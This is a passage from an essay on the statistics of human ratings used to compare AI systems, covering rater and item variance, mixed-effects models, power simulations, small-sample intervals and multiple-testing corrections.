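Clark's remedy combines two ordinary tests, one with participants as the unit of analysis, which gives a statistic called F1, and one with items, which gives F2. Each statistic is the squared ratio of the estimated difference to its standard error. The combined statistic, min F′, is more conservative and is defined by 1/min F′ = 1/F1 + 1/F2. For a paired comparison, this amounts to adding the two squared standard errors.

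The plain study had a standard error of 0.09 with prompts as the unit of analysis and 0.21 with raters. Combining them gives √(0.09² + 0.21²), or about 0.23, so the difference of 0.2 points is less than one standard error from zero. The combined figure is slightly too large in principle, because the residual contributes to both standard errors and is therefore counted twice in min F′.

In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect and counted how often F1, F2 and min F′ each gave a significant result. In extreme cases, the false-positive rates of F1 and F2 were at least ten times the intended rate. Min F′ was very conservative when items varied little or when participants responded to the treatment in much the same way, so it can miss real differences that raters agree on.

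Westfall, Kenny and Judd worked out statistical power for crossed samples in 2014, and Judd and colleagues later extended the calculations to nested and replication designs. Their results show the same kind of limit as the 0.058 in the worked example. If an experiment has only 8 or 32 targets, adding participants raises power only up to a ceiling, even with thousands of participants. In a rater study with a fixed panel of three, adding items likewise raises power only up to a ceiling. Working out how large a difference such a panel can detect on a Likert scale requires simulation.

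### Mixed-effects models

Most researchers now handle the problem with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the average difference between systems together with the variation among raters and among items. It needs no prior averaging, so it can use every score, and it can cope with missing ratings and with raters who overlap on only some items. For the plain study, a suitable model in the widely used R package lme4 is

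`score ~ system + (system | rater) + (system | item) + (1 | rater:item)`

The word `system` outside the brackets estimates the average difference between the systems. The term `(system | rater)` lets each rater have their own level of harshness (a random intercept) and their own preference between the systems (a random slope). The next term does the same for items. The last term allows for a rater who likes or dislikes both answers to a particular prompt.

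The random slopes matter most. A paper may report that it "included rater as a random effect" when its model contained only the intercept, `(1 | rater)`. In a crossed comparison, raters' harshness cancels out of the difference, so the intercept corrects for an error that the difference doesn't contain. A model with only intercepts for raters and items treats raters' preferences as independent noise, and in the worked example the standard error can fall back to roughly 0.022. Judd and colleagues warn of a related mistake, analysing a crossed design as if it were nested, which ignores the variation in one of the samples.

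Researchers have long disagreed about how many of these terms to include. Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily argued in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013) that researchers testing a hypothesis should "keep it maximal" by including every random slope the design allows. In their simulations, models without the slopes produced far too many false positives when the treatment effect varied across participants or items. Using the maximal model reduced power only slightly.

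Bates, Kliegl and colleagues replied in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015) that maximal models are often too complex for the data. Fitting may fail or return a variance of exactly zero or a perfect correlation between two effects. They recommended removing terms that the data don't support. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues added in *Balancing Type I error and power in linear mixed models* (2017) that the maximal model loses power when the true slopes vary little, and that choosing terms by their fit to the data can recover this power without many extra false positives.

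Choosing a model by fit is risky with three raters. In the worked example, if raters' leanings are normally distributed, about 8% of studies would estimate the rater variance as zero or less, although it is the largest source of error. A researcher who tested the rater slope at the 5% level and dropped it if it was not significant would drop it in about 22% of studies. The standard error in those studies would fall from about 0.064 to 0.026. But three raters who agree can still share a leaning that most people lack, so their average may be far from the population's.

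Keeping the rater slope does fairly little harm by comparison. If the raters truly had identical preferences, the 95% interval would extend about 0.06 either side of the estimate with the slope in the model and 0.05 without it. The stronger arguments for simpler models concern analyses with many conditions and correlations, where a maximal model can have dozens of variance terms. A comparison of two systems needs only a few, and the rater slope should be the last of these to be dropped.

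### Whether the raters are a sample at all

All of this assumes that the researchers want to generalise to other raters. They don't need to if the panel is the whole group of interest, such as a company's policy team that decides what counts as a violation. The R-bloggers post similarly concedes that treating stimuli as fixed is not always an error, and that the correct approach is sometimes debatable.

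Another argument for treating raters as fixed is that few panels are random samples of any population. If the raters are three graduate students from one laboratory, their variance describes graduate students in that laboratory, not chatbot users, so it cannot support a p-value meant to apply to people in general. On this view, it is more honest to treat the three as fixed, report their judgements, and leave readers to decide how far the results generalise.

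One reason to treat raters as a sample is that papers draw conclusions such as "humans preferred system B", which are claims about people outside the panel. Judd and colleagues think many failed replications in psychology probably stem from analyses that ignored one of the two samples.

Raters in a convenience panel, such as three students from one laboratory, may be more alike than users are. Their ratings would then underestimate the true rater variance, and treating the raters as fixed would make the underestimate worse by setting that variance to zero. In the worked example, the standard error is 0.026 for a claim about these three raters and 0.064 for a claim about raters in general. With a panel this small, researchers can also report each rater's average difference, which shows the disagreement without a mixed-effects model.

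*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should draw new stimuli by the same standards as new participants, and will often need more stimuli. If new raters repeat an evaluation on the same 100 prompts and get the same result, the result doesn't depend on the original raters, but it may still depend on the prompts.

### Simulated studies built from real ratings

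A direct test of the theory needs a dataset in which very many people rated the same items, and few such datasets exist. Researchers have therefore used the available ratings to build simulators. With a simulator, they can generate a dataset with any number of items and raters, compare two artificial systems whose true difference is known, and repeat the process thousands of times.

In these simulations, people label the items, for example by rating how toxic a comment is, whereas in the plain study they score the systems' answers. The artificial systems predict the human labels, and the system whose predictions are closer to them counts as better. Here K is the number of human responses per item, and usually also the number of responses from each system.

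In *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) asked how well a p-value can be estimated from a single dataset. Their simulated datasets had 1,000 items and five responses per item. System A drew its responses from the same distribution as the humans, and system B's average for each item was shifted by a random amount. Because the researchers controlled the distribution, they could draw fresh data from it to calculate the true p-value and compare it with the estimate from one dataset.

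They tried six versions of the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples, with replacement, from the data and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. When system B's shifts were small (at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1), resampling the items and keeping all five responses gave an estimate within 0.002 of the true p-value. Resampling the items but using only the first response for each was off by 0.063. With a significance threshold of 0.05, an error that large can change whether a result counts as significant. Each figure comes from the metric that worked best with that method, so a typical researcher would get larger errors.

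The best method overall resampled whole items and kept the responses within each item unchanged. This fits the variance formula, because an item's average already contains the residual noise of its five responses, so resampling items includes that noise. But each simulated response was independent of the others given its item, as if a new person had given it, so the simulations could not show what happens when one person rates many items.

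In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted the simulator to seven real datasets and varied the numbers of items and responses. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, to get a significant result on mean absolute error (the average distance between a system's response and the human average). For a fixed total number of ratings, they often got lower p-values by using fewer items with more responses each, up to 100 per item.

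In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging figure with datasets of categorical labels. For every dataset, 1,000 total ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric, and the smallest sufficient total almost always had more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, two of the team, Korn and Welty (2026), concluded that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few.

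The number of ratings a study needs depends on the metric and on how different the systems are, which helps explain why the two totals, 25,000 and 1,000, are so far apart. The lower total is for the most favourable metric on each dataset, but a researcher has to choose the metric before knowing which one that will be.

### Why the metric changes the best split

When the metric is a simple average, the advice to use more raters per item conflicts with the theory. If each rating comes from a different person, as these simulators assume, the rater variance is grouped with the residual variance and the formula becomes σ²(item)/N + [σ²(rater) + σ²(residual)]/(NK). With a fixed budget of NK ratings, the second term is constant and the first shrinks only if N grows. The best plan is therefore to collect one rating on each of as many items as possible.

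Evidence from machine translation supports this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies with the same total number of ratings, collected as either one rating on each of n documents or two on each of n/2. Single ratings consistently gave more stable rankings of the translation systems. Relative translation quality evidently varied more between documents than raters' behaviour did. The comparison covered only one and two ratings per document because the data had only three.

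Mean absolute error behaves differently because it averages the absolute distances between noisy item averages, so noise raises the expected error instead of cancelling out across items. Even a perfect system appears to make errors when few people rate each item. Suppose individual responses to an item have a standard deviation of 0.3, system A matches the humans exactly, and system B is 0.1 too high on every item. With three responses per item from the humans and from each system, A's expected error is 0.195 and B's is 0.211, a gap of only 0.016. With 100 responses, the expected errors are 0.034 and 0.100, and the gap is 0.066. Adding items would make the estimate of the gap more precise, but only adding responses per item can widen it.

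Metrics that compare whole distributions of opinion, such as how many people chose each label, have the same property. Three raters can produce only four splits between "safe" and "unsafe", so a study with three raters per item must pool a very large number of items to distinguish a system that predicts a 60–40 split from one that predicts 75–25.

Metrics based on counting discard most of this detail. Homan and colleagues also tried a metric called Wins, the share of items on which one system is closer to the human average. If system A's error on an item is 0.10 and system B's is 0.12, A wins. If another set of raters moves A's error to 0.11, A still wins, so adding raters to measure the error more precisely would not have changed the result. In their simulations, adding items improved Wins more than adding raters did.

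Similar reasoning applies to accuracy against a majority vote, where researchers take the most common human label as correct and count how often the system matches it. If 80% of people would call a reply unsafe, a majority of three raters will do so 90% of the time, and a majority of five 94% of the time. Further raters can barely change the answer, so the money is better spent on another item. Korn and Welty generally advise using more items when the measure is a majority vote and more raters when the aim is to capture the range of opinion.

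The advice depends on the items being fairly clear-cut. If only 55% of people would call the reply unsafe, the majority vote of three raters matches the majority view 57% of the time, and that of 101 raters matches it only about 84% of the time. On contested items, a small panel's majority vote is therefore little better than chance, and a system can lose marks for agreeing with most people.

### Following raters from item to item

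The earlier simulators treated every response as if it came from a new person, so they left out the largest term in the worked example. Pandita, Welty, Korn and Homan include it by using datasets that record who gave each rating. In DICES, 123 raters each judged the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations. The Toxicity dataset has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters, with one small group rating all 20 comments in each batch. In D3code, 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 items for offensiveness.

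Instead of fitting a distribution, the researchers resampled the actual ratings in three ways:

- In whole-rater resampling, they drew a set of items and a set of raters, and used those raters' scores on all the chosen items. A rater's habits therefore carried over from item to item, as in a crossed design. Only DICES allows this.
- In per-item resampling, they drew the items and then drew raters separately for each item. This breaks the link between one person's scores on different items, as the earlier simulators did.
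- In batch resampling, they drew batches of items, then items within each batch, and then raters from the people who had rated that batch. This keeps each rater's habits within a batch. They used it for Toxicity.

For each simulated study, the researchers drew a set of human labels and created two systems from further draws. System A consisted of other people's ratings of the same items, which made it as good as a human panel. They built System B the same way but replaced a fraction of its responses at random. They tested eight metrics on totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 100 raters per item, with 1,000 repetitions.

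With 30% of B's responses altered and a total of 5,000 DICES ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 under per-item resampling and 0.045 under whole-rater resampling. Both calculations used the same data and budget, but only the second accounted for which scores came from the same person. Both values fall below 0.05, but the gap mattered more when the systems were harder to tell apart. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that reached significance with 20% of B's responses altered.

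| Metric | DICES, per item | DICES, whole raters | Toxicity, per item | Toxicity, batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25,000 | none up to 50,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| F1 score | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Wins | 2,500 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

(The F1 score here is a measure of how well the system's labels match the majority labels, and has no connection with Clark's F1.)

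On Toxicity, accuracy needed five times as many ratings to reach significance under batch resampling. The ratio was the same with 30% of the responses altered, where the total rose from 500 to 2,500. The exact multiple is uncertain because the researchers tried only a few totals. A result that was significant at 500 ratings but not at 250 could have needed anywhere from 251 to 500, and the result at 2,500 could have needed any number from 1,001 to 2,500. The true increase could therefore be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold.

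The direction agrees with the variance formula. Per-item resampling divides the rater variance by the total number of ratings, while whole-rater resampling divides it by the number of raters. Batches fall in between, because each rater's habits affect 20 comments instead of the whole dataset. The best number of raters per item also rose when the calculation tracked raters. For mean absolute error, it rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on Toxicity with 30% of responses altered.

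The results fit the rule about majority votes less well. For accuracy, one rater per item was best on Toxicity, as the rule predicts, but 40 were best on DICES and 100 on D3code. A plausible reason is that the raters of DICES and D3code were more evenly split over safety and offensiveness, so small panels often picked the minority view. A researcher can check for this in a pilot study by having a larger panel rate a few dozen items and seeing how evenly the votes split.

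These results probably understate the value of using more items. The researchers damaged system B by altering responses at random, so it was worse than A by a broadly similar amount on every item. One real system may be better than another at medical questions and worse at jokes, and σ²(item) measures this variation. On DICES, the best design for mean absolute error with 1,000 ratings in total had 100 raters and only ten conversations. Ten conversations might be enough to detect evenly spread damage, but they would be a poor basis for comparing two real chatbots.

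### A check with real systems

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages. More than 1,900 native speakers made over 120,000 choices between paired recordings of the same sentence, a scale few studies can afford. The researchers then took smaller samples of the data and checked how closely each one reproduced the full study's ranking.

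The target was a rank correlation of 0.95, where identical rankings score 1. Reaching it took about 100 raters with seven systems and about 200 with five. With 200 raters, it took about 1,000 different sentences to rank five or seven systems and about 500 to rank three. Both samples had to be large, as the variance formula predicts when raters and items each contribute their own error.

The figures may be too low for other comparisons. Each smaller sample was drawn from the full dataset it was compared with, so some of the agreement was automatic. The systems' win rates also ranged widely, from 19% to 70%, but the second and third systems, at 57% and 56%, remained statistically tied after tens of thousands of comparisons each.

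Anand and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the recorded preferences, and they do not describe keeping each rater's choices together. If they resampled the choices separately, the intervals leave out part of the rater variance, as per-item resampling did on DICES. This omission matters far less with 1,900 raters than with three, because differences between raters then add little to the variance of the estimate.

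## Simulated experiments: what size of difference a small study can detect

The variance formula gives the standard error of a comparison, but a researcher planning a study also needs to know how often the planned test would detect a real difference of a given size. When a few people each rate many items, researchers usually estimate this by simulating the study with a difference of that size built in.

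### The procedure

Card and colleagues set out the simulation in steps that suit almost any design:

1. Choose the true difference between the systems, the numbers of raters and items, and the amount of variation from each source.
2. Generate one artificial set of ratings from those assumptions.
3. Run the test planned for the real study, and record the p-value and the direction of the estimated difference.
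4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Calculate the share of repetitions in which the p-value was at or below 0.05 and the direction was right. This share is the power.

The direction matters because a significant result in favour of the worse system is a mistake. Running the same program with a true difference of zero checks the planned test. Only about 5% of the simulated studies should then be significant, and a much higher share means the test doesn't suit the design.

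The procedure assumes that the researcher fixes the sample size in advance. Card and colleagues point out that anyone who keeps collecting data and retesting will eventually get a significant result, even if the systems are equally good.

A power estimate from simulation has sampling error. With 200 repetitions and a true power of 80%, its standard error is about 3 percentage points. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) planned its human evaluation with 300 simulated studies per sample size and a target power of 90%. It estimated power at 87% for a sample of 60 and 92% for a sample of 80, and chose 80 as the minimum. The 95% intervals were 83% to 90.7% and 89% to 95%. Both include 90%, so either sample size could have met the target. A simulated study counted as a success if it recovered the ranking of the systems, regardless of its p-value. Researchers can replace significance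 with a goal like this in steps 3 and 5.

### Seven numbers to assume

For Likert ratings, Card and colleagues generate each score from a mixed-effects model:

score = baseline + rater level + item level + (effect + rater leaning + item leaning) × system + residual

Here `system` is 0 for A and 1 for B. A simulation needs the baseline, the effect and the standard deviations of the five other terms. The table gives the two sets of standard deviations used, on a 0-to-1 scale. One point on a 1-to-5 scale equals 0.25 on this scale.

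| Parameter | Meaning | Low variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Average score of system A | – | – |
| Effect size | Average difference between B and A | varied | varied |
| Rater level | Differences in harshness | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rater leaning | Differences in preference between A and B | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Item level | Some items get higher scores from everyone | 0.01 | 0.04 |
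| Item leaning | B's advantage changes from item to item | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Residual | Everything else in a single score | 0.16 | 0.26 |

A pilot study on the real task is the most relevant source for these numbers, but a small pilot estimates some of them imprecisely. With three raters, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of their leanings runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. Published raw ratings can come from far more people. The code that Card and colleagues released includes one notebook that fits the model to a public dataset and another that runs the power simulation, though they warn that both need adapting for each new case.

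A researcher with neither source can try a range of guesses and report the power for each. The smallest effect size tried should be the smallest difference that would matter to someone choosing between the systems, because the difference seen in a pilot is too noisy to base a plan on.

### What three raters and 100 items can detect

Card and colleagues simulated 200 experiments for each combination of settings, with every rater scoring every item. In the high-variance setting, three raters and 100 items reached 80% power only when the true difference was about 0.2 or more, which is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even in the low-variance setting, reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 (0.2 points) with 100 items required at least ten raters.

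The variance formula gives similar answers without a simulation. A design's minimum detectable effect, the true difference it has 80% power to detect at the usual significance threshold, is about 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96 to reach the threshold and 0.84 for the margin above it. With the standard deviations above, the minimum detectable effect is the following number of points on a 1-to-5 scale.

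| Raters | Items | High variance | Low variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The 0.2-point lead in the plain study is below every figure in the high-variance column.

The figures for three raters are too optimistic because they are based on treating a result as significant once it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Card and colleagues used the same cut-off. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) object that this cut-off is right only when the data give a precise estimate of the standard error, and that the developers of lme4, the software involved, advise against this practice.

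With three raters, the high-variance design has only about 2.2 degrees of freedom, so the significance threshold should be about four standard errors instead of 1.96. At 1.96, nearly one in five comparisons of equally good systems would come out significant. With the correct threshold, the power to detect a difference of 0.2 falls from about 80% to about 40%, and the minimum detectable effect rises to roughly one and a half points on the five-point scale, a size few published improvements reach.

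The assumed variances may also be unreliable. They come from a convenience sample of six datasets, each with 15 to 176 raters. Three of the datasets have a residual of 0.23 or more, and all three come from one study, by Hashimoto and colleagues. The other three have residuals between 0.12 and 0.16, no higher than the low-variance setting, although Card and colleagues call the high-variance setting typical of most of the six. The high-variance results may therefore reflect the rating task used by Hashimoto and colleagues more than rating tasks in general.

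All six datasets date from 2019 or 2020, and their raters judged text from much weaker models, often for fluency or for how typical it sounded. Nobody has shown that people vary by the same amount when they judge whether a current chatbot's refusal was reasonable. The simulations are better evidence of how power depends on the design than of the exact difference a new study could detect.

"Three raters" can mean three people who rate everything, as Card and colleagues simulated, or a larger pool of people who share the work, which Howcroft and Rieser think is more realistic. They simulated each person rating 25 texts, so three ratings for each of 200 texts require 24 people. If a paper reports only "three ratings per item", readers can't tell which design it used, and the two designs have very different power.

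### Treating ordered categories as numbers

Howcroft and Rieser were mainly concerned with another problem, the usual assumption that the steps on a Likert scale are equal. They propose an ordered probit model, which assumes that each text has an underlying quality on a continuous scale and that raters divide this scale into categories at a series of thresholds. A text whose perceived quality falls between the third and fourth thresholds gets a 4. The analysis estimates the thresholds from the data, so they need not be evenly spaced, and it measures the difference between systems on the underlying scale.

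Average scores can hide a difference between systems. Suppose a five-point scale has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and perceived quality varies around each system's mean with a standard deviation of 1. If system A's mean is 0 and B's is 0.3, their average scores are 3.00 and 3.29. If their means are 1.8 and 2.1, their average scores are 4.51 and 4.67. The means differ by 0.3 in both cases, but the gap in average scores is only about half as large near the top of the scale, because many of A's texts already get a 5 and cannot score higher.

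To compare the power of ordinal and linear mixed-effects models, Howcroft and Rieser fitted ordered probit models to existing ratings, including four of the datasets that Card and colleagues had used. They then simulated 100 experiments for each combination of 50, 100 or 500 items per system, three or ten ratings per text, and four sizes of difference, and analysed each experiment with both models. The ordinal model was always more powerful, and with 50 items it had about as much power as the linear model had with 100. Its advantage was largest for small differences and noisy ratings, and nearly disappeared when the ratings varied very little.

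Most of the estimated differences in the real datasets were small, with nine of the 12 below 0.46 on the underlying scale, or about three-quarters of the distance between neighbouring thresholds. With 100 items and three ratings per text, detecting a difference of 0.46 with 80% power required the ordinal model, except in the low-variance setting.

The comparison favours the ordinal model somewhat, because an ordinal process generated the data, whereas real raters may not apply stable thresholds to a single underlying quality. None of the four simulated differences was zero, so the results don't show whether the ordinal model produced more false positives as well as more detections. It may well have, because the linear analysis corrected its p-values for the limited number of raters and the ordinal software makes no such correction.

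Changing the analysis requires no extra ratings, so the ordinal model is still a sensible choice for Likert data. But it cannot make up for a panel of three, because the panel's shared leaning would shift the underlying scale just as it shifts the average. Howcroft and Rieser also recommend reducing noise in the ratings themselves. When people with clearer definitions and some training rated one set of texts again, they agreed more closely.

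### A study that planned its number of raters

*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes its power analysis in enough detail to check. A topic model sorts a collection of documents into themes and represents each theme by a list of words. In one task, people rated on a three-point scale how closely the words in a list were related. In the other, they tried to spot an "intruder" word that the researchers had added to the list.

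The researchers imagined two models with 50 topics each, one of which had four fewer coherent topics. For the intruder task, they assumed that a rater finds the intruder 85% of the time in a coherent topic and guesses correctly one time in six in an incoherent one. They then looked for how many raters it would take for a one-tailed test to be significant in 90% of simulations. Two influential earlier studies used eight raters per topic, which was too few by that standard.

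The main text gives a minimum of 15 raters per topic for both tasks, while the appendix gives 15 for the ratings and 25 for the intruder task. The appendix's numbers fit the assumptions better, because 15 raters would give only about 74% power on the intruder task. The published scores for individual topics, such as 23%, 65% and 77%, are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests the researchers collected about 26 answers per topic.

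The simulated raters had no personal leanings and differed only by chance. Leaving out personal leanings would be a serious omission with a panel of three, but it matters less here because each participant saw only a quarter of the questions, so many people contributed. The surveys, including a pilot, cost $2,084.91 in total.

The larger sample gave the researchers firmer grounds for questioning an automated measure of topic quality. One newer model scored clearly best on that measure. People were better at spotting intruders in that model's topics, but they rated an older model's topics higher.

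### Significant results that are too large

A study with low power will probably miss a real difference, and if it does find one, it is likely to overstate its size. In the voting example, the true preference for B is 65%, but with 25 people the result is significant for B only if at least 72% vote for it. Significant results for B average 76%.

Statisticians call this exaggeration a Type M error, where M stands for magnitude. They usually measure it by dividing the average size of the significant estimates by the size of the true effect. A Type S error is a significant result with the wrong sign, and its rate is the share of significant results that favour the worse system. Researchers can estimate both from the simulation they use to calculate power, by comparing the estimates from significant repetitions with the difference built into the simulation.

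The table gives exact or nearly exact values for the voting example. The effect is the distance from an even split, so a 65% preference is an effect of 15 percentage points.

| True preference for B | People | Power | Average exaggeration | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100 | 83% | 1.1 times | under 0.1% |
| 65% | 25 | 31% | 1.7 times | under 0.1% |
| 55% | 100 | 13% | 2.6 times | about 1% |
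| 55% | 25 | 6% | 4.9 times | 8% |

As the true preference gets closer to 50%, significant results seriously exaggerate its size well before they carry a serious risk of favouring the wrong system. With 25 people and a true preference of 65%, a significant result almost certainly identifies the more popular system but overstates how many people prefer it. At 55%, the exaggeration is much larger, and about one in 12 significant results favours the less popular system.

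*Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) reports a similar case from a simulated experiment with both participants and items. Power was 9%, significant estimates averaged five times the true effect, and 6% of them had the wrong sign.

A panel of three raters can easily produce the same problem. In the high-variance setting, with 100 items and a true difference of 0.05, the standard error is 0.068. If we treat that value as known exactly, for simplicity, the estimate must exceed about 0.13 to be significant. The power is about 11%, and the average significant estimate is about 0.17, more than three times the true difference. On a five-point scale, a true improvement of 0.2 points would be published as nearly 0.7 points.

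### Power calculated after the study

Power calculated from the observed difference only restates the p-value. Suppose, for example, that the estimate is exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, so that p = 0.05. If the true difference equals that estimate, a repeated study would reach p < 0.05 half the time, so the "observed power" is 50%.

In an ordinary two-sided test, each p-value corresponds to a fixed observed power: p = 0.30 to about 18%, p = 0.13 to about 33%, and p = 0.01 to about 73%. A non-significant result always has an observed power below about 50%, whether the systems are identical or the sample was too small to separate them. A researcher who cites low observed power as evidence that a larger study would have succeeded is only restating that the result was not significant.

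*JUDGEBERT* (2025) presents a measure of whether simplified legal text keeps its meaning. It uses the online script from Card and colleagues to calculate a power of 0.33 for the comparison between its two best automatic metrics. If the calculation used the observed difference, this figure gives about the same information as a p-value of 0.13.

A significant result doesn't show that a study had high power, since underpowered studies sometimes reach significance by luck. After a study, the confidence interval is more informative than power calculated from the observed difference, because it shows which differences remain plausible. It is also legitimate to check whether the design was adequate by calculating power for a difference chosen independently of the results, such as the smallest one that would change a decision.

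### Intervals and tests with fewer than 100 items

The calculations so far assume that a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time. With few items, the intervals from some common methods contain it much less often. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many methods in simulations and built the best ones into a free package, evalstats. The simulations covered yes-or-no results, continuous scores and Likert scores, mostly with 15 to 100 items.

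The clearest warning is about the bootstrap. The table shows how often, in simulated data, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference between two systems tested on the same items.

| Data and method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, ordinary bootstrap | 63% | 76% | 83% | 89% |
| Yes or no, Bonett–Price interval | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Likert, ordinary bootstrap | 91% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
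| Likert, ordinary t interval | 94% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The bootstrap resamples only the observed data. If raters check 15 answers from one system and find none harmful, every resample also contains no harmful answers, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for a single rate, runs from 0% to about 20%.

Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, but the table suggests that they are unreliable mainly for yes-or-no data. Their reliability also depends on the cases simulated, and the artificial data included extremely lopsided ones, such as two systems that almost never fail. On samples from real benchmarks, the ordinary bootstrap interval for yes-or-no differences contained the true difference 83% of the time with 15 items, 91% with 30 and about 95% with 100. These results do not contradict the simulations by Wein and colleagues,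 in which resampling whole items worked well, because those simulations used 1,000 items.

Significance tests were more reliable than intervals. For scores, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between the systems by size instead of averaging them. For yes-or-no results, Arawjo recommends a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the two systems differed.

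The package reports no statistics for samples of fewer than 15 items. Arawjo describes this floor as a necessary cut-off, loosely based on the simulations, in which false positives were hardest to control at 15 items without losing power. Nothing changes abruptly between 14 and 15 items. A sample of 15 is still far too small to detect most differences, and a valid interval from it will usually be very wide.

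None of these methods treats the raters as a sample from a larger group. They take one score per item, and Arawjo leaves designs with several raters to future work. If a study averages three people's scores on each of 80 items, the resulting interval is therefore sound only for those three people's judgements. For a claim about other people, the sample size is three, well below the minimum of 15.

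### When a small study is reasonable

A small study can still be worth running as a pilot. Three people rating 30 items can reveal that the instructions are ambiguous, that one question makes no sense for half the prompts, or that every answer gets a 5. Their ratings can also provide a rough estimate of the residual variance. The researchers should then report what they changed and leave the ranking of the systems to the main study. If they changed the task because of the pilot ratings, they should not pool those ratings with the later ones.

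A small study can also be justified when the expected difference is large. If one system is better by half the scale, or two points out of five, a study with three raters and 100 items would detect the difference more than 90% of the time, even with high variance and the correct threshold. Howcroft and Rieser accept that simple yes-or-no questions and a simple test may be enough in such cases. But researchers have to guess the size of the difference in advance, and if they guess wrong, the data can't settle the question. Researchers who rely on a large difference should therefore state their study's minimum detectable effect.

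Some claims don't require comparing averages. One clear example is enough to show that a model can produce dangerous instructions, if the raters can recognise them. Showing that a model cannot produce them is much harder. If raters find no dangerous answers among 100, the true rate could still be nearly 4%, even if the raters never miss one.

The hardest case is a task that only scarce and expensive experts can judge, such as medical advice or legal reasoning. A few raters may be enough if training has given them similar standards. Three raters whose leanings have a standard deviation of 0.04 contribute as little rater error as 23 raters with a standard deviation of 0.11. But experts may not be this consistent, and three are too few to show that they are. Without earlier data from a larger group of experts, the researchers can report how these three judged the answers, but cannot conclude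 that experts in general prefer one system.

Card and colleagues advise researchers to consider whether a comparison is worth running if it is likely to be underpowered. When only three specialists are available, it may be better to have them check each answer for serious errors, which can be useful to know about even if the study cannot rank the systems.

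## Many tests on one set of ratings

The power calculations so far concern a single test, but few studies run only one. Researchers who compare four systems have six pairs to test. If their raters score helpfulness, accuracy and tone separately, the six tests become 18. Suppose the four systems are equally good. Each test then has a 5% chance of producing a false positive, a significant difference that does not exist. If the 18 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%.

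Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate, where a family is the set of tests that a researcher considers together. The number of tests grows quickly with the number of models and prompts. Comparing every pair of eight models on a single score takes 28 tests. Arawjo gives the example of eight models, each tried with five prompts, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs. If all the combinations were equally good, an average of 39 pairs would still differ significantly at the usual threshold.

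### Three corrections applied to one list

Suppose raters compare two systems on five criteria, and the tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.032, 0.035 and 0.30. Four of the five are below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at or below 0.05/5 = 0.01. Only 0.004 passes. However the tests are related, the correction keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, here five times 1%.

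Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/5, the second with 0.05/4, the third with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here 0.004 passes at 0.01 and 0.011 passes at 0.0125, but 0.032 fails at 0.0167. The threshold can rise because a false positive can occur only when a null hypothesis is true, and each correct rejection leaves fewer null hypotheses that could be true.

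The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results (counted as zero if there are none). With five tests, the researcher compares the smallest p-value with 1/5 of 0.05, the next with 2/5 of 0.05, and so on. The researcher then finds the largest p-value that meets its own threshold and declares it and every smaller one significant.

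| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010: significant | 0.010: significant | 0.010: significant |
| 0.011 | 0.010: not | 0.0125: significant | 0.020: significant |
| 0.032 | 0.010: not | 0.0167: not | 0.030: significant |
| 0.035 | 0.010: not | not reached | 0.040: significant |
| 0.30 | 0.010: not | not reached | 0.050: not |

The third p-value misses its own Benjamini–Hochberg threshold but counts as significant because the fourth meets the next one.

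Controlling the false discovery rate is appropriate for screening, where researchers will check every hit again and can tolerate a few false positives. If a paper will claim its system is better when any one of the tests succeeds, it is better to control the family-wise error rate.

### Tests that share raters and items

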